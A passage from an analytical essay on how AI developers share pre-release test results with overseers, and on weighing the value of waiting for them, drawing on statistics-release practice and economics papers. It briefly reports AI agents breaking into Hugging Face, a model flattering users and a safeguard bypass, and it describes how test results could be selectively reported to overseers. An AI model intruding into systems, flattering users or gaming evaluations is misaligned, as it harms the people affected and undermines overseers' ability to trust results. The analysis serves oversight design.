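The simplest protection is to tell fewer people. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a particular result, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people leaks it is then 1 − 0.99^n, or about 10% for 10 people, 40% for 50 and 63% for 100. On these invented odds, the growth of Britain's GDP list would have made a leak about four times as likely. Lindner similarly argued that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, so somebody was bound to let it out. A short list also makes it easier to find the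 leaker.

But each person left off the list might have noticed something the others missed. Since 2017, Britain's statisticians have allowed early access only in exceptional cases, when someone needs a figure "to act or make a decision in the public interest". For example, a few people at the Bank of England have seen inflation figures early when publication was due shortly before an interest-rate decision. Ministers preparing their comments no longer qualify. An AI developer could apply the same test. A board deciding whether to release a model needs the results early, and so does an agency repairing software the model can attack. An official who only wants to prepare for journalists' questions can wait.

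Secure rooms let people study information without taking it away. Statistics offices have used them for journalists, who typically get 30 to 60 minutes to read the figures and write their stories before publication. The US Department of Labor had trouble enforcing the rules for its secure room. One person used a phone inside, and news organisations installed equipment that staff couldn't check. The arrangement also let news agencies send figures to high-speed traders at the exact moment of release, while most people waited for a slower web page. The department ended the arrangement in May 2020.

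An evaluator can read a table of figures in half an hour, but testing a model takes days and often requires the evaluator's own software. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of what each evaluator opened, and on-site rooms for the most sensitive documents. Evaluators could also examine parts of a model's inner workings through an interface, without receiving the weights. All of these measures require time from the developer's staff, who are often busy preparing the launch. Encryption-based methods could allow deeper access without exposing secrets, but they aren't yet efficient enough for routine use on large models.

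A developer can also send a summary instead of the raw results, which works well when the details are the dangerous part. A regulator can learn that testers broke through a safeguard, and how much the model then helped them, without seeing the prompts they used. A summary doesn't help when the conclusion itself is secret, as with an inflation figure or a finding that a model can break into classified systems.

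Summaries also make claims harder to check, as Anthropic found when the US government gave it only verbal evidence of the Fable 5 bypass. One compromise is to let a few officials inspect the raw results at the developer's offices and give everyone else the summary.

Delaying publication gives the developer time to fix a problem before attackers hear of it. The EU Code usually limits such delays to 30 business days, with an exception for findings whose publication would materially increase the risk. The exception sensibly covers working instructions for a jailbreak that nobody can yet block. But a developer might also invoke it for findings that are merely embarrassing. An evaluator would find that hard to dispute because the developer usually knows more about what an attacker could do with a result.

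Even the normal limit of 30 business days, or about six weeks, can be too long. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after launching the hosted version. If a developer on that schedule used the full limit, the public would hear of a dangerous flaw about a month after the weights were published, when the model could no longer be recalled. By then it would be too late to urge the developer, which would have known of the flaw before publishing, to keep the weights private.

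The threat of punishment has few downsides if it works, but it has gaps. British regulators would have pursued insider trading in shares or government bonds, but the currency market was unregulated, which made it attractive to anyone with a leaked figure. The US Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in a hearing, even if they break confidentiality rules such as those in the June 2026 order on early access. Barring evaluators who have unpublished results from trading shares in AI and security companies would remove one temptation with almost no harm to the evidence.

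Heavy penalties, such as a ruinous lawsuit, can also keep honest evaluators quiet about a danger when their contract doesn't make clear whether they can disclose it. Contracts can reduce this problem by explicitly allowing evaluators to report serious dangers to a regulator, even before they are allowed to tell the public.

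## How can the value of waiting be weighed against its costs?

Waiting for a test result delays a product that may well be safe, and showing the result to overseers early creates a risk of leaks. Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends mainly on how much the result is likely to improve the decision. This improvement, called the value of information, is the expected outcome when the decision can depend on the result minus the expected outcome when it can't.

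### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it gains 100 if it is safe and loses 900 if it isn't. (All the numbers in this example are invented, and the unit could be anything that puts benefits and harms on one scale.) If the developer releases the model without a test, the expected outcome is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50.

A test is available that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the developer releases the model only when the test doesn't flag it, the expected outcome is

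0.95 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 900 = 76.5.

So the result is worth 26.5. The test is valuable even though about 70% of the models it flags are safe, because a 30% chance of losing 900 outweighs a 70% chance of gaining 100.

Suppose the developer releases the model first and recalls it if the test later flags the model. By then, a share h of the gains and losses has already occurred. The test result can affect only the rest, so it is worth 26.5(1 − h), which is 26.5h less than if the developer had waited for it before release. If the delay causes a loss of 3 and the expected loss from leaks is 1, waiting is better when h is greater than 4/26.5, or about 0.15. With open weights, h is 1 because nobody can recall the copies.

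This assumes that overseers always recall a flagged model, but the histories of the Boeing 737 MAX and Makena suggest they won't always do so. If overseers act on a late result with probability a, the result is worth only 26.5(1 − h)a.

| Situation | Value of the late result | Gain from waiting | Gain after costs of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted model, h = 0.1, certain recall | 23.9 | 2.7 | −1.4 |
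| Hosted model, h = 0.2, certain recall | 21.2 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Hosted model, h = 0.2, recall half the time | 10.6 | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| Open-weight model, h = 1 | 0 | 26.5 | 22.5 |

In this example, doubt about whether overseers will act matters more than the harm done before the result arrives. If overseers would recall fewer than about 85% of flagged models, waiting is the better choice even when h is zero.

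### What the example leaves out

The loss from delay is hard to estimate. Suppose the model will be useful for two years, until a better one replaces it, and waiting a month cuts that to 23 months. The delay then forfeits 1/24 of 76.5, or about 3. But if gains and losses both build up evenly, only 1/24 of them occur in the first month, so waiting gains 1.1. Under these assumptions, waiting is never worthwhile for a hosted model that overseers would reliably recall, because even the untested model does more good than harm on average while it is on the market.

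The answer changes if the harm comes sooner than the benefits. Attackers might rush to use a new hacking model before people have repaired their software, so that half the losses occur in a month that brings only 1/24 of the benefits. Waiting is then worth 17.6. Less is also lost by waiting if the delay only postpones the benefits, as it would if the model's replacement were delayed by the same amount.

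Several other assumptions favour one side or the other:

- Recall costs nothing in the example. In reality it disrupts customers, which makes waiting more attractive.
- The developer scraps every flagged model. A developer that can repair the model gets more out of the test, especially before anyone depends on the product.
- The late result is no better than the early one. Evidence from real use is often better, which is a reason to release sooner.
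- A 5% chance of losing 900 counts the same as a certain loss of 45. Many people would pay more than 45 to avoid that gamble, and for them a warning is worth more.

### Irreversible choices

Economists worked out much of this theory for environmental decisions. The founding papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974).

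In a simple example, a government could turn a forest into farmland for a benefit of 10 this year, but nobody could restore the forest afterwards. There is an 80% chance that farming the land will bring a further net gain of 100, and a 20% chance that the forest contains something so valuable that losing it means a net loss of 200. By next year, researchers will know what the forest was worth.

If the government clears the forest now, the expected outcome is 10 + 80 − 40 = 50. If it waits a year and clears only if the news is good, it gives up the 10 but avoids the possible loss, so the expected outcome is 80, which is 30 better. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, uses that term for the extra expected value from waiting.

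A government that forgot about the coming research would make the wrong choice, because it would see a project that was profitable on average and no reason to give up this year's benefit. It would make this mistake even without a taste for gambling, since the calculation uses only averages.

Irreversibility doesn't always justify waiting. If clearing the forest brought 50 this year instead of 10, going ahead would be worth 90, while waiting would still be worth 80. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress this point in *Quasi-Option Value* while defending the original result. People who ignore future information understate the case for preservation, but immediate development can still be right.

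The result is firmest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) review later work that found exceptions when people can choose how much to invest and benefits don't rise in proportion to the investment, but argue that the true exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. People also seem to follow the rule without being taught it. In an experiment that Rauchs and Willinger (1996) report in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, participants' choices strongly supported Henry's prediction that people commit less today when they expect more information.

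Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, but also can't reverse the warming that occurs while they wait for better science. Holding back an AI model that finds software flaws has a similar drawback, since defenders can't get back the months they could have spent using it.

### Why one model favours slow adoption of AI

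Economists have since applied these ideas to AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine a new technology that could spread through every sector of the economy. It makes output grow faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors cannot go back to the old technology, and the damage is proportional to the new one's capability.

Society learns about the risk by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come, so more sectors should adopt the technology. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the chance to about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%. After a disaster, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to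 five times their output.

With these figures, and with the old technology growing at 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. A faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because its growth makes the eventual damage larger, and makes future output so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. When the possible damage is small, faster growth should instead speed up adoption.

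Companies adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In the worked example, if the developer would suffer only 300 of the 900 in damage, the test would be worth 26.5 to society but only 2.5 to the developer, which is less than the cost of the delay. Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxing the use of the technology, and also barring it from the sectors where it could do the most damage until the risk has fallen.

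The figure of 40 to 60 years is not a recommendation for how long to hold back a particular model. Acemoglu and Lensman say their conclusions depend on their assumptions and should be interpreted cautiously. They also note that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent misuse.

### What if only use reveals the harm?

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption, so that society can discover a harm only by using AI and is more likely to notice it the more it uses AI. In this model, waiting reveals nothing about harms.

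Using the earlier figures, suppose that in each of two equally important periods, a released model produces a gain of 100 if it is safe or a loss of 900 if it is dangerous. If people could never learn which it was, they should release it only if the chance of danger was below 10%. If full release in the first period would reveal the answer, and they could then withdraw a dangerous model, they should release it at any chance of danger up to about 18%. At 15%, for example, they would lose 50 on average in the first period but gain 85 on average in the second.

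If overseers can't withdraw a model after release, their best approach depends on whether they expect it to do more good than harm. If they do, they should be more cautious, because what they learn from the release is useful only if they have held part of it back. If they expect more harm than good, they may want to try the model on a small scale, even if they would otherwise have rejected it.

Gans compares both ways of learning with a situation in which nobody can learn anything:

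| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only by using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| Without using it | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about where the information comes from. The strength of each side's case also depends on whether adoption is reversible. Both models use extreme assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn just as quickly when nobody uses the technology. They defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans assumes that full adoption reveals any harm by the next period, but hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT without anyone being able to say how often it made a mental health crisis worse.

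Fisher and Hanemann discussed the same disagreement in 1985. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down. They thought cases like the forest were more common in environmental disputes. They also pointed out that even when only development yields information, a small amount of development may be enough, such as drilling a few exploratory wells.

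For AI, the value of waiting depends on the danger. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps with hacking, or flatters users as GPT-4o did, without releasing it to the public, so waiting for those results makes sense. Delaying the launch wouldn't reveal a harm that affects one user in 100,000, or one that develops over months of use, unless the developer used the time to run a trial.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, concludes that unless people are already very worried about AI's harms, a pause in AI development makes sense only if they can learn about those harms during the pause. That is right if learning is the only purpose, but people can also use a pause to build defences. In a newspaper commentary, Gans (2024) recommended making AI adoption more reversible, which would let people learn from use with less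 lasting harm.

### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning, from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up and can't later scale back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harm or gains more from success.

Their solution is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and changes the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that no other rule guarantees society a better outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what the company wants.

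A company that wants to go too fast will usually go right up to the regulator's limit, which does no harm because the regulator would have gone that far anyway. If the company goes more slowly than the limit allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. The regulator therefore doesn't need to find out what the company knows.

They also show that, of the best rules, this is the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But the proof assumes that the regulator weighs new evidence rationally, and real regulators can be slow to reverse an earlier judgement, as with the 737 MAX.

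A staged release could work this way, with the cap on users rising as evidence accumulates. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, they also judged that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the next month.

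### How health services choose between release and research

Health services often have to decide whether to pay for a promising treatment before the evidence is complete. They can fund it for everyone while research continues, or only for patients in a suitable study. Health economists call the first option approval with research and the second use only in research.

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, turn this choice into a series of seven questions:

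1. Is the treatment expected to be worth its cost?
2. Does it have significant costs that nobody can recover?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Could that research take place if the treatment were approved, or if it weren't?
5. Will other uncertainties, such as future prices, resolve themselves over time?
6. Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs?
7. Are the benefits of approval greater than what it would make people give up?

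The fourth question matters because approval can prevent the study that was supposed to justify it. Patients may refuse to risk being given a placebo, a concern that also arose over Makena. Doctors may think the trial unethical, and the manufacturer has less reason to pay for it. If approval would stop the study, the health service has to weigh the benefit of early access for today's patients against the benefit of better evidence for future patients. It may then be better to use a treatment only in research, even if it looks worthwhile on average.

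Unrecoverable costs can lead to the same answer even when the study would continue. Suppose a hospital buys a machine for £1 million and expects to use it for ten years. If a study shows after two years that the treatment doesn't work, the hospital has wasted roughly £800,000 that it could have saved by waiting for the study. A treatment that needs no machine can cause a similar loss if it costs a lot at the start and its benefits come only years later.

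How much a delay matters depends partly on the illness. Someone with a chronic disease can often start treatment later, when more is known, but someone with an acute illness can't, so a delay has the same effect on that patient as a refusal.

Sometimes there is a reason not to wait, because wide use may be the only way to learn about rare side effects or identify the patients who benefit most. Claxton and colleagues conclude that a health service can then be right to approve a treatment it doesn't expect to be worth its cost, provided the research is valuable enough to make up for the loss. Gans makes the same argument about AI.

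An AI developer could ask the same questions. Use only in research would mean a closed trial, and approval with research would mean a general release with monitoring. Many studies can be done just as well after release, such as tests of a hosted model's abilities. Comparing people who use the model with people who don't is much harder once everyone can get it. The developer may also lose interest, because its staff will have moved on to the next model.

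Nobody can recall published weights or recover the work that customers put into building products around a model. A developer could reduce the amount of work lost by telling early customers that the model is on trial and may disappear, so that they don't come to rely on it.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The worked example depends heavily on the 5% chance of danger, which nobody can measure for a new kind of model. The table shows how the value of the test changes with that chance.

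| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without the test | Best choice with the test | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Release: 90 | Release whatever the result: 90 | 0 |
| 5% | Release: 50 | Release if unflagged: 76.5 | 26.5 |
| 10% | Either: 0 | Release if unflagged: 63 | 63 |
| 20% | Don't release: 0 | Release if unflagged: 36 | 36 |
| 40% | Don't release: 0 | Don't release whatever the result: 0 | 0 |

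The test is worth most to someone who can't decide whether to release the model. Someone who thinks the danger is 1% would release it whatever the result, and someone who thinks the danger is 40% would withhold it whatever the result, so both consider the test useless.

People who disagree about the chance of danger can still use the calculation. For an open-weight model, with the same costs of 4, waiting is the best choice for anyone who puts that chance between about 2% and 32%. An overseer may be confident that the true figure is in that range without knowing exactly what it is.

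Another approach is to ignore the probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case. Bouglet and Vergnaud found in *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* that this doesn't necessarily lead to more flexible decisions than averaging outcomes by their probabilities, even though it sounds as though it would always favour keeping one's options open.

### When the loss is extreme

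If releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 900, nobody should release a model untested. Nobody should release one after a clean result either, because the test misses one dangerous model in five. Testing first and releasing only after a clean result would have an expected outcome of 85.5 − 100 = −14.5. The test would then be worth nothing, despite the higher stakes, because neither result would justify a release. Before a release with these stakes, overseers would need a much more sensitive test or a way to limit the damage.

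Estimates of expected loss become unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If a disaster would cost a billion, lowering its probability from one in a million to one in ten million lowers the expected loss from 1,000 to 100. No feasible amount of testing can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a guess.

Human extinction raises a further problem because nobody would be left to enjoy later gains. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage and output trade off at a constant rate, but acknowledge that this may not hold for existential risks. They cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that the amount of existential risk worth accepting for growth depends greatly on how much people dislike risk. Someone who thinks extra wealth soon stops improving life very much will accept far less danger for the sake of growth.

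### When the developer controls the test

In the example, the test catches a fixed 80% of dangerous models. In practice, the developer often chooses the test, runs it and decides when to report. Suppose the developer can run the test ten times, with independent results, and show overseers only one clean result. A dangerous model would get at least one clean result 89% of the time, and the value of the test would fall from 26.5 to about 5, while overseers would still believe that it catches 80% of dangerous models.

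The developer can also schedule the test so that the result arrives after launch. With h at 0.2 and a at 0.5, this cuts the test's value from 26.5 to 10.6. And because the developer knows more than anyone else about the cost of a delay, it can exaggerate that cost.

Overseers can guard against much of this by agreeing in advance on the test, the date and the result that would stop the release. They should also ask to see every run, including those the developer considers faulty. A developer may have good reasons to discard a run, but overseers can judge those reasons only if they know the run took place.
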